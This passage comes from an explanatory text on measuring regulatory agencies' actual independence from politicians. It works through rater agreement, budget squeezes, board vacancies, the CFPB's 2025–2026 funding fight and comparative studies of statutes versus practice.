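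The correction works only if both managers read the cases in the same way and judge their own agencies by the standard they apply to P and Q. Vignettes therefore correct for managers who use the rating scale differently, but not for a manager who judges her own agency by a more generous standard than she applies to the invented regulators.

### How far raters agree

When several people rate the same agency, how closely they agree shows whether they are observing the same thing. For example, two panels of two experts might each rate three agencies from 0 to 10.

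| Agency | Panel 1 | Panel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| X | 8 and 7 | 8 and 3 |
| Y | 5 and 4 | 5 and 7 |
| Z | 3 and 2 | 4 and 2 |

Both panels gave the same six ratings but distributed them differently among the agencies. Krippendorff's alpha compares the gaps between ratings of the same agency with the gaps between any two ratings in the panel. In Panel 1, the two ratings of each agency differ by 1, so the average squared gap within agencies is 1, while the average between any two of the six ratings is 10.7. Alpha is 1 − 1 ÷ 10.7, or 0.91. In Panel 2, the squared gaps within agencies are 25, 4 and 4, which average 11. Alpha is therefore about zero, and the ratings are no more useful than if they had been assigned to the agencies at random.

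Hanretty and Koop rejected Freedom House's rule of law scores partly because they found no information on how reliably its coders worked. However, agreement among coders does not prove accuracy, because four experts who all rely on the same newspaper will agree even if it is wrong.

An average of only a few experts' ratings is imprecise. If experts' ratings of the same agency typically differ from their mean by 2 points, the average of three ratings will typically be about 1.2 points away from the average a very large panel would give, and the average of 25 will be about 0.4 points away. Three or four experts therefore cannot reliably rank two regulators a point apart, though they can explain why a regulator's chair resigned.

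### When a survey should overrule a departure count

A record of few departures is weak evidence of independence, so a good survey can outweigh it. Suppose an agency has had one head for 15 years and a VUL of zero, but a third of its case officers report dropping a case because of how the ministry might react. If firms or lawyers who deal with the agency separately describe the same episodes, an assessor should not treat the agency as independent. Complaints from only one group are a reason to check the files, since staff may resent a head who overrules them for good reasons.

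A favourable survey should not outweigh a bad record. If three heads left within months of a change of government, high marks from the current head are weak evidence of independence, because the government chose her. The assessor should change the verdict only on evidence about why the heads left, such as a planned retirement or a better job elsewhere.

Where an agency is new or has seen only one change of government, its departures provide almost no evidence of its independence, and researchers have to rely mostly on the survey. Surveys are also better suited to following one agency over time, or several in one country, because the respondents are more likely to share a standard. For comparisons between countries, departure dates are safer unless the survey used vignettes. The survey and the departures should cover the same years, since staff who answered in 2021 cannot report on a minister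 who took office in 2023.

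## Tracking budgets, staff and vacant seats

A regulator can have a secure head with no party ties, and staff who report no calls from the ministry, but too few people to do its job. The measures described so far would not detect this. If an agency loses half its inspectors but keeps its head, its TOR and VUL don't change, and funding rules have little weight in a formal independence index. The agency's accounts, staff numbers and list of board members are better evidence.

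### How a government can squeeze an agency

A minister who resents the invented electricity regulator's price decisions can do a lot of damage without amending the law. The government can keep the budget flat while prices and cases rise. The finance ministry can ban new hires, so the regulator cannot recruit economists even when it has the money. Ministers can also give the regulator new duties without new money. If the same 80 people must also handle consumer complaints, they will open fewer price inquiries even though nobody has cut the budget.

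A finance ministry can even block spending that it has already approved, including money that the power companies paid in fees. Portuguese finance ministers have long used such freezes, called *cativações*, to hold down public spending. *O Estado Regulador em Portugal* (Lourenço, Ferro and colleagues, 2022) concluded that the country's framework law for regulators made their decisions more impartial but kept restrictions on their independence, and that the possibility of political interference still disturbs that independence in practice.

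### Empty seats

Many boards can't make decisions without a quorum, a minimum number of members taking part. Suppose a board has five members, a quorum of three and staggered five-year terms, so that one term ends each year. If a new government fills none of the vacancies, the board will have only two members after three years and will be unable to make decisions in the last year of a four-year parliament. Legislators stagger terms to stop a new government from replacing everyone at once, but staggering only delays a government that is willing to leave the board without a quorum.

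Some statutes let members stay after their terms end until a successor arrives. This preserves the quorum, but the government can then replace a member whenever it chooses, so she no longer has the security of a fixed term.

An assessor can measure vacancies by counting seat-months. In the example, three seats on a five-member board stand empty for 36, 24 and 12 months over four years, which is 72 of 240 seat-months, or 30 percent. The board also lacks a quorum for 12 of the 48 months. It helps to record when each seat fell vacant and when the government nominated a successor, because a parliament can also cause a long vacancy by delaying a nomination.

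An agency can lose its quorum without anyone intending it. The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees interstate power and gas markets, has five seats and needs three members for a quorum. In February 2017 a commissioner resigned after President Trump gave the chair to a colleague, which left two members. The commission could not vote until August, so it could not approve major gas pipelines that the administration wanted built.

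Neglect can also leave a body inactive for longer than hostility would. The Portugal Post's *Portugal's Oversight Agencies Face Budget Audit* (2026) reports that CICDR, the Portuguese commission against racial discrimination, has been paralysed since October 2023. The outlet attributes parliament's review of 13 oversight bodies to budget pressure and operational breakdowns.

### Measuring a squeeze

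For each year, the assessor should record how much the agency requested, how much it received and how much it spent. Suppose the electricity regulator requests €12 million, receives €10 million and spends €8.5 million. The government made the €2 million cut openly, in the budget. The unspent €1.5 million could result from a spending freeze, a hiring ban or ordinary difficulty in finding staff, so the assessor should look into the cause. Many agencies ask for more than they expect to get, so a sudden change in the gap between the amounts requested and received is more informative than the size of the gap.

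The next step is to adjust the budget for prices and workload. Suppose the regulator starts with a budget of €10 million and 1,000 cases a year, or €10,000 per case. Its budget then stays flat for five years, while prices rise by 3 percent a year and cases by 8 percent a year.

- The budget buys what €8.63 million bought at the start (10 ÷ 1.03⁵).
- The caseload is 1,469 (1,000 × 1.08⁵).
- The regulator has about €5,870 per case in the original prices, or 59 percent of what it had.

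Although no one announced a cut, inflation alone would have reduced real funding per case to 86 percent of its original level, and the extra cases alone would have reduced it to 68 percent. To keep real funding per case constant, the regulator would have needed about €17 million by the fifth year, an increase of 11.2 percent every year.

Regulators spend most of their money on staff, so a pay index is usually better than consumer prices for adjusting their budgets for inflation. Cases also differ in size. If the growth in cases came entirely from simple complaints that take an hour each, the 59 percent figure overstates the pressure on the agency's resources, and the assessor should weight cases by the time they take.

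The assessor then compares the agency with similar ones. If the regulator lost 20 percent of its budget after inflation over three years and nine comparable agencies lost an average of 15 percent, only 5 percentage points are left to explain. If the other nine lost nothing, the cut looks targeted. Even then, if the cuts had nothing to do with the regulator's quarrels, it would have a one in ten chance of being the worst hit of the ten.

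If the comparison leaves it unclear why a budget was cut, the timing helps to settle the question. The relevant date is when the government decided on the cut, not when the money ran out. A quarrel in March cannot have caused a cut that parliament approved the previous December, but it might explain a spending freeze in April.

### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) regulates mortgages, student loans and other consumer finance. Congress created it in 2010 and funded it outside the annual budget. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Budget* (2025), the CFPB's director decides how much money the bureau needs and requests it each quarter from the Federal Reserve, the central bank. Congress capped those requests at an amount based on the Federal Reserve's operating expenses in 2009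 and adjusted each year for changes in public employees' pay.

The table compares the cap with the requests. The fiscal year runs from October to September.

| Fiscal year | Cap ($ million) | Requested ($ million) | Share of cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 598 | 518 | 87% |
| 2024 | 785 | 729 | 93% |
| 2025, original cap | 823 | 494 | 60% |
| 2025, after Congress cut the cap | 446 | 494 | 111% |
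| 2026 | 467 | 273 | 58% |

President Trump dismissed the CFPB's director, Rohit Chopra, soon after taking office in January 2025. Chopra had already requested the $494 million for the first half of the fiscal year. Russell Vought, who also runs the White House budget office, has been acting director since February 2025. He requested nothing for the rest of the fiscal year and funded the CFPB from its reserves. In July Congress lowered the cap from 12 to 6.5 percent of the 2009 expenses.

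In November 2025 government lawyers argued that the CFPB could not request any money. The statute entitles it to a share of the Federal Reserve's "combined earnings", which they read as profits, and the Federal Reserve had none. The CFPB received $0 in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Fed transfers funds to CFPB for agency operations* (2026). In December a federal judge rejected the argument and ordered Vought to request funds. She found that the administration was "actively and unabashedly trying to shut the agency down", according to KIOS's *1 year into Trump's second term, a consumer watchdog agency* (2026).

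Vought then requested $145 million for the second quarter and $75.8 million for the third, according to Bloomberg Law's *Vought Cuts Quarterly CFPB Funding Request by Almost Half* (2026). In *Funds Transfer Request, FY 2026 Quarter 4* (2026), Vought asked for $51.7 million to comply with the court's injunction. He added that the CFPB could do its legal duties "with a significantly smaller budget".

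The 2026 requests total about $273 million. The pay index used to adjust the cap rose by roughly 10 percent between 2024 and 2026, so this money buys about a third of what the 2024 requests bought. Congress lowered the cap, but that accounts for only part of the fall, because Vought requested less than 60 percent of the new cap.

### Money spent and work done

The CFPB's spending fell much later than its work did, so its accounts alone would have made it look busy. *Impacts of Certain CFPB Workforce and Contract Actions on Agency Operations* (2026), a review by the inspector general for the Federal Reserve and the CFPB, found that the CFPB spent $549.6 million between January 2025 and January 2026, about 88 percent of it on pay and benefits.

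In February 2025, the leaders of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) ordered staff to stop work. In one two-week pay period, employees recorded 115,726 hours of paid leave, equivalent to about 1,447 full-time employees on leave for the whole period. The orders paused 274 examinations of financial firms and 80 investigations. Spending on staff travel, which includes examiners' visits to firms, fell from about $500,000 a month to about $2,500. The CFPB completed 200 examinations in 2024 and scheduled 64 for 2026.

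Some of the damage will last after the budget is restored. As of January 2026, the CFPB had done no work on its programme for certifying examiners since the stop-work orders. A later government could restore the money in a year, but training examiners would take longer.

The leadership also tried to cut staff directly, sending layoff notices in April 2025 to more than 1,400 people, about 87 percent of the workforce. A judge suspended the notices the next day. GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, published in December 2026 by Congress's audit office, found that staff still fell by 679, or almost 40 percent, between January 2025 and July 2026. Those people retired or left voluntarily, so a count of dismissals would miss them. The CFPB also closed 83 percent of its ongoing examinations and dropped 57 percent of its enforcement cases. It has started one new enforcement case under its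 new priorities, compared with 8 to 56 a year in the past.

In March 2026 Vought approved a plan for a workforce of about 550. GAO describes this as a cut of 1,152 posts, while the inspector general gives 618. Both figures are probably right. The higher one seems to be measured from the roughly 1,700 posts before Trump's second term, and the lower one from the staff who remained. An assessor who measures only from the current headcount will understate the cuts if staff have already been driven out.

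According to AP's *White House scales back plan to dismantle the CFPB* (2026), the CFPB's deputy director wrote that the smaller budget made it "mathematically impossible" to comply with the law without cutting staff. The budget cut only partly explains the staff cuts, because the new cap is 54 percent of the old one but the plan keeps 32 percent of the posts. The plan is on hold because the court has paused the case until the Senate confirms a new director or, failing that, until 4 January 2027.

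### What self-funding protects

Self-funding kept the CFPB out of the yearly budget negotiations, in which Congress can shrink an agency without passing a separate law. The CFPB had determined opponents in Congress from the start, and they introduced many bills to change its funding, but the 12 percent formula survived until July 2025. The Supreme Court upheld the arrangement 7–2 in 2024. This is decent evidence that self-funding makes it harder for outsiders to deprive an agency of money.

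This funding arrangement offers much less protection against the agency's own head. The statute lets the director decide how much money is "reasonably necessary", so a president who can replace the director can choose someone who thinks the agency needs very little. This happened before on a smaller scale, when acting director Mick Mulvaney requested nothing for one quarter of fiscal 2018 and spent reserves instead. Reserves can carry an agency through a dispute with a hostile legislature, but both acting directors used them as a reason not to request more money.

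Courts have limited the damage. Legal 500's *Court Vacates CFPB Director's Bid To Zero Out Funds* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a federal court in Oregon became the third to reject the government's reading of "combined earnings". But a judge can more easily order an unwilling director to request money than decide how much an agency needs, and the requests after the December order kept shrinking.

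The CFPB is unusual in drawing its funding from the central bank. Other self-funded financial regulators in the United States mostly charge fees to the firms they oversee or earn investment income. Fee income can fall in a crisis, when firms shrink or fail and the regulator has more work. A finance ministry may also cap how much of it the regulator can spend. If an electricity regulator collects €12 million but may spend only €10 million, the assessor should record both amounts and find out who keeps the difference.

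Article 52 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires governments to give each supervisory authority the staff and money it needs. This gives an authority a legal argument if it is underfunded or understaffed, but the article sets no amount, so the authority would have to prove what it needs. The CFPB's funding formula was more precise and easier to enforce, though it set a maximum but no minimum.

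Congress can also end self-funding altogether. National Law Review's *House Financial Services Committee Approves Legislation to Place CFPB Under Congressional Appropriations* (2026) describes a bill that a House committee approved in September 2026 by 28 votes to 21. The bill would move the CFPB into the annual budget and require it to review its existing rules, a new duty for a much smaller staff.

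### Other explanations for a shrinking agency

A falling budget is weak evidence of political pressure when every agency's budget is falling. Some of the CFPB's staff losses were likewise part of government-wide cuts. It offered a resignation scheme that was open across the government, and it dismissed its probationary employees, as other federal agencies did. An assessor should subtract the average staff loss at other agencies before attributing the rest to a campaign against the CFPB. Government-wide cuts do not explain the stop-work orders or the refusal to request available money.

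Efficiency is another possible reason. If the electricity regulator's staff had become 2 percent more productive every year, its effective resources per case would have fallen to 65 percent instead of 59. Productivity would have had to grow 11.2 percent a year to offset the decline. An agency that has become more efficient should still decide about as many cases, as quickly as before, and win as many of them in court.

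The CFPB's leadership gives a similar defence. In a letter printed in GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), an earlier report from January, the bureau's chief legal officer wrote that Vought was trying to "right-size this bloated agency". He accused the agency of having targeted disfavoured companies and said Congress had agreed by cutting its funding. But the CFPB is also doing less work. National Law Review's *CFPB's Latest Semiannual Report Highlights a Dramatic Shift* (2026) notes that it closed about 40 percent of its pending investigations in the year to June 2026, partly because it no longer prioritises markets such as student lending.

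The head of the president's budget office decided how much money the CFPB would request and what work it would do, so the agency's actual independence from the president was very low. A measure of actual independence depends less on why a decision was made than on who made it, so this holds whether or not the cuts were wise. Voters may well have wanted the change of policy, and the inspector general declined to judge the right number of staff or examinations, noting that the statute sets no minimum.

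The hardest case to detect is an agency that cuts its enforcement in advance to protect its budget. For example, an electricity regulator might receive its full budget in the autumn because it dropped an inquiry into a state-owned power company in the spring. A steady budget, like a long-serving head, is therefore only weak evidence of independence, and a generous increase may even be a reward for giving in.

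An assessor can check whether the regulator opens fewer cases in the months before each budget decision, or fewer against firms with close ties to ministers. Either pattern could be a sign of political pressure, but it could also have an innocent cause, such as staff holidays or a quiet market. The next step is to ask the staff who worked on any dropped cases why they stopped.

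## Comparing law with practice and explaining the gap

An assessor who has scored the statutes of many agencies and recorded what has happened to their heads and budgets can check whether agencies with stronger legal protection are also freer from political influence in practice.

There are good reasons to expect some connection between legal and actual independence. A minister who cannot lawfully dismiss a regulator has one less way to threaten it. Hanretty and Koop add that some politicians think it improper to interfere with a body that parliament has made independent, while others hold back because they expect criticism. But these restraints depend on courts, coalition partners, journalists and voters, so the same clause may protect a regulator well in one country and poorly in another.

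### Influences other than the statute

The other influences that come up most often are the rule of law, the number of veto players, the political salience of the agency's work, and the agency's age.

A rule of law indicator measures how far law and courts bind those in power. Regulators often act somewhat like courts, such as when they hear both sides of a dispute or impose a fine. Hanretty and Koop reason that a government used to accepting court rulings it dislikes will tend to accept a regulator's rulings too. Strong courts may also protect regulators more directly, since a regulator fired unlawfully can sue with some hope of winning.

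More veto players should mean more independence in practice, because punishing a regulator often takes a new law or a cabinet decision. If one party governs alone, a minister who wants to cut the electricity regulator's powers has to persuade only her own colleagues, but in a three-party coalition, any partner that likes the regulator's decisions can block the change.

Political salience is the importance that politicians attach to a subject. Their time is limited, so they are likely to put more effort into controlling the regulator of household electricity prices than the regulator of food additives.

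Older agencies may be more independent in practice because they have had time to build expertise, a reputation and allies, and because ministers have grown used to leaving them alone. Gilardi and Maggetti connect this to the literature on agency life cycles, which describes how agencies slowly gain autonomy after their creation.

### Sixteen regulators and fuzzy sets

Maggetti (2007), in *De facto independence after delegation*, compared 16 regulators of finance, competition and telecommunications in ten Western European countries. His evidence on independence from politicians went well beyond departures. It covered:

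- how often people moved between politics and the agency
- how often the agency and politicians were in contact
- politicians' influence on its budget and its internal organisation
- the party ties of its appointees
- its political vulnerability
- outside influence on its regulatory decisions.

A similar list covered independence from the regulated firms.

Gilardi and Maggetti found only a weak relationship between the 16 agencies' scores for independence in law and in practice. An agency scoring 0.1 higher in law scored on average 0.037 higher in practice, and the legal scores accounted for only 5 percent of the variation in the practice scores. Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, and Sweden's competition authority seemed more independent in practice than in law. Sweden's financial regulator and the Dutch telecommunications regulator had strong legal independence but much less independence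 in practice.

Calling BaFin freer in practice than in law assumes that a score of 0.5 means the same on both scales, which nobody has shown. It is safer to say that BaFin was freer in practice than other agencies with similar statutes.

Sixteen cases are too few for a regression with several variables, and Maggetti used fuzzy-set analysis instead. The researcher scores each agency from 0 to 1 on how fully it belongs to sets such as "agencies with strong statutes" and "agencies free from politicians". A strong statute is sufficient for freedom if every agency scores at least as high on freedom as on statute strength. It is necessary if no agency scores higher on freedom than on statute strength. To test two conditions together, the researcher uses the lower of an agency's two scores, since the agency meets both conditions only as far as it meets the weaker one. Four invented agencies show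 how this works.

| Agency | Strong statute | Several veto players | Both together | Free in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| L | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| M | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| N | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

A strong statute is not sufficient for freedom, because agency K has one but has little freedom. It is not necessary either, because agency L has a lot of freedom under a weak statute. Having several veto players is also not sufficient, because agency N has them and is not free. But no agency's score for the combination of a strong statute and several veto players exceeds its score for freedom, so the combination is sufficient. Real data rarely fit this pattern exactly, and analysts usually tolerate small exceptions.

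Maggetti found that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice, and that agencies' age, veto players and European networks of regulators had a decisive impact. According to Gilardi and Maggetti's summary, agencies with a lot of freedom from politicians tended to be old, or to combine a strong statute with several veto players in the political system. The networks mattered for independence from industry, because regulators active in them gained expertise and information from their counterparts abroad, and potential allies in disputes. Such allies might also help against a minister, but Maggetti's evidence on networks concerns independence from industry.

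Maggetti's study is good evidence that a strong statute does not guarantee actual independence, but it cannot settle whether a strong statute helps on average. Formal independence can matter even if it is neither necessary nor sufficient for actual independence, just as smoking is a major cause of lung cancer without being necessary or sufficient for it. In Maggetti's own results, a strong statute is part of one of the routes to actual independence. The plotted line is very uncertain. Its slope is 0.37 with a standard error of 0.43, so the data are compatible with any slope from about −0.55 to 1.3, a range that includes both no effect and a one-for-one effect. The 16 legal scores lie roughly between 0.4 and 0.7, so the sample contains no agency with a really weak statute for comparison.

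### Eighty-seven agencies in 17 countries

Hanretty and Koop studied that question with more agencies and a narrower measure of conduct, the combined score from TOR and VUL. Their 87 agencies come from 17 Western European countries and the seven sectors that Gilardi had scored. They used a multilevel regression, which estimates how much the score changes when one factor changes and the others stay the same, and gives each country its own baseline. The separate baselines are necessary because agencies in the same country share a parliament, courts and political habits, so five Danish agencies provide less information than five agencies from different countries.

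The full model has seven variables: the statute, the rule of law, veto players, salience, population, income per head and how far firms coordinate instead of simply competing. Hanretty and Koop measured the rule of law with the World Bank's indicator, which combines 77 measures from 31 sources.

The variables have different units, so the table compares their effects by multiplying each of Hanretty and Koop's estimates by the variable's standard deviation. One standard deviation in the rule of law is about the difference between Spain and the United Kingdom. The last two columns apply the separate TOR and VUL models to an agency that starts at the sample average, where heads stay 5.3 years and 9 percent of government changes bring a new head.

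| Variable | One standard deviation | Change in independence score | Heads' average tenure becomes | VUL becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal independence | 0.22 | +0.25 | 6.0 years | 5% |
| Rule of law | 0.40 | +0.56 | 7.8 years | 1% |
| Veto players | 1.40 | +0.24 | 5.4 years | 3% |

Formal independence does seem to matter, since its estimated effect on the combined score is 3.3 times its standard error, more than chance would usually produce. But the effect is modest, given that the independence score has a standard deviation of 0.82, and the rule of law has more than twice the effect. Hanretty and Koop conclude that more protective provisions should not be expected to bring major changes.

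They describe the effect of the statute as around 0.2 and larger than that of veto players, but the two effects are practically equal in the full model. In a reduced model with only three variables, veto players have a slightly larger effect, at 0.28 against 0.23. The effect of veto players comes almost entirely through VUL. Veto players make it harder to replace a head after a change of government, but in the model of TOR they have no significant effect on how long heads stay.

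Salience had no effect. Even allowing for uncertainty, one standard deviation of salience moves the independence score by no more than about 0.15 in either direction. This result is fairly firm, but the measure of salience is crude. Hanretty and Koop used published scores for the importance of the ministry to which each agency is linked, so a minor agency under a major ministry counts as highly salient. The Norwegian officials, by contrast, rated public debate in their own field, and those who rated it as more intense paid more attention to political signals. Salience may well affect officials' decisions even if it doesn't affect when agency heads leave.

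Larger countries had more independent regulators. Hanretty and Koop suggest that politicians and regulators are more likely to have close ties in small states, where governments can also easily identify supporters to reward and opponents to punish. They warn that the link with population may be an artefact. When they added population to the three main variables, the model estimated every country's baseline as zero, a sign that it had too many variables for the data.

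### How a correlation of 0.03 can hide an effect

Hanretty and Koop found a correlation of only 0.03 between agencies' legal and actual independence before adding any controls. This raw correlation is not enough to conclude that statutes have no effect.

A hypothetical example with four agencies shows why that would be premature. Agencies A1 and A2 are in a country with a strong rule of law, and B1 and B2 are in one with a weak rule of law.

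| Agency | Rule of law | Formal independence | Independence in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Strong | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| A2 | Strong | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| B1 | Weak | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| B2 | Weak | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Within each country, the agency that scores 0.4 higher on legal independence also scores 0.4 higher on actual independence. Across all four agencies, however, the correlation between the two scores is zero. The country with a weak rule of law has stronger statutes, but its politicians respect them less, so the two influences cancel out. Comparing agencies in similar conditions, as a regression tries to do, reveals the effect of the statutes.

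In Western Europe, regulators can have more independence on paper in countries where the rule of law is weaker. According to Gilardi and Maggetti, the typical regulator scores below 0.3 for formal independence in Germany and Austria but above 0.6 in Italy, where the rule of law is much weaker. Law and practice also diverge when governments face few veto players, because these governments tend to write stronger statutes but also find it easier to sanction an agency.

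A correlation of 0.03 corresponds to a slope of about 0.1, compared with about 1.05 in the reduced model. This cancelling would account for the whole difference if the strength of statutes had a correlation of only about −0.27 with both the rule of law and the number of veto players.

The explanation is plausible, but it makes the finding depend on the controls. If the World Bank's indicator is a poor measure of what restrains politicians, or if some other national trait matters more, the estimated effect of the statute could be too high or too low. Comparing only agencies in the same country would remove all national differences but leave differences between sectors, which Hanretty and Koop did not control for directly. For example, telecommunications regulators have strong statutes, and their heads may also get more job offers from industry than the heads of environmental agencies. That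 would make strong statutes look less protective than they are.

### What it would take to turn Greece's regulator into Germany's

Hanretty and Koop illustrate the size of the effects with two financial regulators, Greece's HCMC and Germany's BaFin. BaFin's independence score is almost 2.25 higher than HCMC's, a gap of nearly three standard deviations. They calculate what Greece would have to change to close it.

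No single change would be enough for Greece's HCMC to overtake BaFin. Raising an agency's formal independence from the lowest score in the sample (0) to the highest (0.99) adds about 1.1, half of what Greece needs. Moving from the weakest rule of law in the sample to the strongest adds about 1.85, and going from one veto player to more than six adds about 0.9. Greece would have to match Norway's rule of law and also give HCMC the third-highest formal independence of all 87 agencies.

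Copying the German statute would not help HCMC much, because BaFin seemed freer in practice than its statute suggested. BaFin's advantage must come largely from conditions in Germany. Hanretty and Koop are still optimistic about changing statutes, because a parliament can rewrite one in a few months, while nobody knows a comparably simple way to improve the rule of law. That is fair, but a typical improvement in the statute, worth 0.25, would close only about a ninth of the gap between HCMC and BaFin.

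### How firm the estimates are

The estimated effect of formal independence is no longer statistically significant when VUL uses a nine- or twelve-month window instead of a six-month one. Its p-value, the probability of seeing an estimate at least this far from zero if the true effect were zero, rises to slightly above 0.10, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. The estimate is then only about 1.6 times its standard error, half the ratio with the six-month window.

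The longer windows may just add noise, because a twelve-month window includes about twice as many coincidental departures as a six-month one. But strong statutes might also delay political replacements without preventing them. A new government that has to negotiate a resignation might need eight months instead of three, and VUL with a six-month window would then count the delay as protection. To investigate, an assessor can check what happened to each head six to twelve months after an election.

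The estimates for the rule of law are larger and do not share this weakness, but the 87 agencies have only 17 different rule of law scores, one for each country, so one or two unusual countries could have a lot of influence. Hanretty and Koop also ran an ordinary regression with a correction for this grouping, and the same variables remained significant. Such corrections tend to understate uncertainty with so few groups, but the estimate for the rule of law is more than six times its standard error and would probably still be significant. Replacing the World Bank's indicator with Freedom House's changed the results little.

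Hanretty and Koop cite work by Jordana and Ramió, who used measures based on turnover and found Latin American regulators less independent on average than Western European ones. This fits with the weaker rule of law in Latin America, but the regions also differ in wealth, party systems and much else.

Hanretty and Koop's findings on agency age disagree with Maggetti's. Hanretty and Koop found that age did not significantly predict independence and dropped it from their models. A ten-year-old agency cannot have had a head who served for 15 years, so young agencies tend to have high turnover rates for purely arithmetical reasons. Because this should, if anything, have favoured an effect of age on TOR, the lack of one is slightly stronger evidence than it looks. However, Maggetti's indicators include contacts with politicians and politicians' influence on decisions, and age might improve an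 agency's position on those without changing when its heads leave.

Hanretty and Koop point out that their data do not allow a proper test of the effect of age. They compare different agencies and do not follow the same agency as it gets older. Old agencies are also concentrated in certain countries and sectors, so comparing old agencies with young ones partly means comparing those countries and sectors with others.

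Comparing agencies at one point in time, or over their whole existence, also cannot show that strong statutes cause independence in practice. A government that respects regulators may write a strong statute and leave the agency alone, but it might have left the agency alone under a weak statute too. Controlling for a rule-of-law indicator removes only the part of this attitude that the indicator captures.

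### Evidence from courts

Courts offer a useful comparison, because researchers have studied judges' independence in far more countries and over a longer period. The results are just as divided. Melton reports in *Does De Jure Judicial Independence Really Matter?* that some studies find no relationship between the formal rules and judges' independence in practice. Others find a significant relationship, and one of them describes the formal rules as the most powerful predictor.

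Across the European Union countries in the European Commission's Justice Scoreboard, citizens see their courts as less independent where the law contains more rules meant to protect judges. Differences in social trust may explain this. In countries where people generally trust each other, courts tend to be more independent in practice, and legislators write fewer protections into the law. The four invented agencies showed the same pattern, with the rule of law in place of trust. The raw relationship therefore need not mean that protecting judges makes them less independent.

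Hayo and Voigt (2021), in *Judicial Independence*, used data on countries around the world from 1950 to 2018 and found that judges very commonly have less independence in practice than in law. The gap tended to be smaller in countries with more veto players, press freedom and democracy, and larger in those with more corruption.

Press freedom and corruption are also worth testing as explanations of the gap for regulators. If ministers hold back from interfering because they fear criticism, somebody has to be able to report interference. Hanretty and Koop's sample could hardly have shown an effect of either democracy or press freedom, because the Western European countries it covered are all established democracies with a fairly free press.

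A country with a small gap between law and practice can still have little independence. Suppose one country scores 0.8 for law and 0.5 for practice, and another scores 0.4 and 0.3. The second country has the smaller gap but less independent courts. If a factor is associated with a smaller gap, it may have improved practice, or legislators may have promised less. The second explanation is plausible for veto players, since having more of them is associated with weaker legal independence for regulators. An assessor should therefore report the scores for law and practice as well as the difference.

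The comparison between courts and regulators is also limited because constitutions often protect judges, while an ordinary law is usually enough to reorganise or abolish a regulator. The same legal guarantee may therefore be easier to break when it protects a regulator than when it protects a court.

### Following the same agencies over time

Hayo and Voigt's data cover nearly seven decades. Similar data on regulators would allow a better test because researchers could compare the same agency before and after a change in its statute, holding constant everything about the country that did not change.

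Suppose that ten agencies receive stronger dismissal protection in 2005 and ten similar ones do not. In the decade before, the chance that a head leaves in a given year is 20 percent in the first group and 18 percent in the second. In the decade after, it is 14 and 16 percent. The departure rate fell by 6 percentage points where the law changed and by 2 points elsewhere, so the new law might account for the remaining 4. But the first group's decline is only from 20 departures to 14, a difference that chance could easily produce. A convincing study would need many more agencies. It would also have to account for governments choosing when to change the law, since a government that strengthens protection may already have decided to interfere less.

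Statutes can also become weaker over time. When this takes back powers or independence granted earlier, it is called de-delegation. *National de-delegation in multi-level settings* (Rangoni and Thatcher, 2022) describes how national politicians in Europe gave regulators significant powers over markets such as communications and energy and then politicised them.

This adds another possible reason for the weak correlation between law and practice. Suppose that an energy regulator resists ministers for ten years under the same head, and the government then amends the law to weaken it. A researcher who scores the new statute but counts how often the head changed during those ten years will record a weak law and an independent agency. The government changed the law because the agency had been independent, but in the data the case looks like evidence that statutes don't matter. Scoring and dating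 each version of the statute separately avoids this error.

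## Assessing electricity and telecom regulators in developing countries

The comparisons of law and practice so far come mostly from Western Europe. Many developing countries also created regulators for electricity, telephones and water, hoping to attract private investment. In *Handbook for Evaluating Infrastructure Regulatory Systems*, Brown, Stern and colleagues (2006) count more than 200 new infrastructure regulators worldwide in 15 years. They report considerable evidence that investors and consumers were often disappointed, and they recommend regular evaluations.

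Lenders were one audience for such evaluations. Keith Palmer, chairman of the Emerging Africa Infrastructure Fund, endorsed Brown and colleagues' handbook as the kind of toolkit bankers need to understand regulatory risk in a country where they are lending for the first time.

According to PPIAF's *Toolkit for Public-Private Partnerships in Roads & Highways* (2009), a guide from an infrastructure advisory body, governments have a strong incentive to keep prices no higher than running costs once an investment is in place. Existing customers also gain from this, but people without a connection lose, because a company that only covers its running costs cannot pay for new lines. In Africa the prosperous urban population is usually connected and most of the rural poor are not, so a minister who holds down the tariff helps the better-off at the expense of the rural poor, who will not notice the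 loss.

The African Development Bank (2025) estimates that more than 595 million Africans lack electricity and that electricity financing falls short by about $25 billion a year. It says weak regulation and utilities' poor finances discourage private investment.

When the state owns the power company, a minister who cannot give orders to the regulator may still be able to give them to the company. Scores based on statutes and counts of how often regulators leave office miss this, which is one reason lenders wanted assessments that also looked at decisions and prices.

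### How a country assessment works

Brown and colleagues' method is a structured case study of a single country. According to the World Bank's summary of their handbook, officials deciding on a reform typically want to know whether a specific change suits their own system and are not interested in studies that prove general propositions about regulation. The evaluators should be respected people who know infrastructure regulation and the country's politics, economy and law. They collect a set list of documents, send out questionnaires, conduct interviews and, if possible, compare the country with others.

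One part of the assessment covers governance, meaning how the regulator makes its decisions. Brown and colleagues set out ten principles for governance, including independence, accountability, predictability and integrity. They add fifteen more detailed standards on matters such as financing, appeals and ethics. Independence and "requisite powers" are separate principles, so an evaluator can assess each on its own, whereas Gilardi's index combines them.

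Another part covers substance, meaning what the regulator decides. Jon Stern, one of the handbook's authors, describes this part in a seminar presentation. In Stern (2006), *Regulatory Decisions and Sector Outcomes*, a decision includes any inaction that materially affects consumers, producers or investors. Stern sorts bad decisions into two lists:

- Omissions, such as failing to monitor costs, or failing to raise tariffs that are far too low to keep the company solvent.
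- Active mistakes, such as reopening privatisation agreements after a change of government, or setting prices on the assumption that the government will pay subsidies it probably won't.

The list of omissions helps detect a regulator who defers to the minister without being asked. If she never reviews the tariff, it will drift away from costs, and an evaluator can measure the gap.

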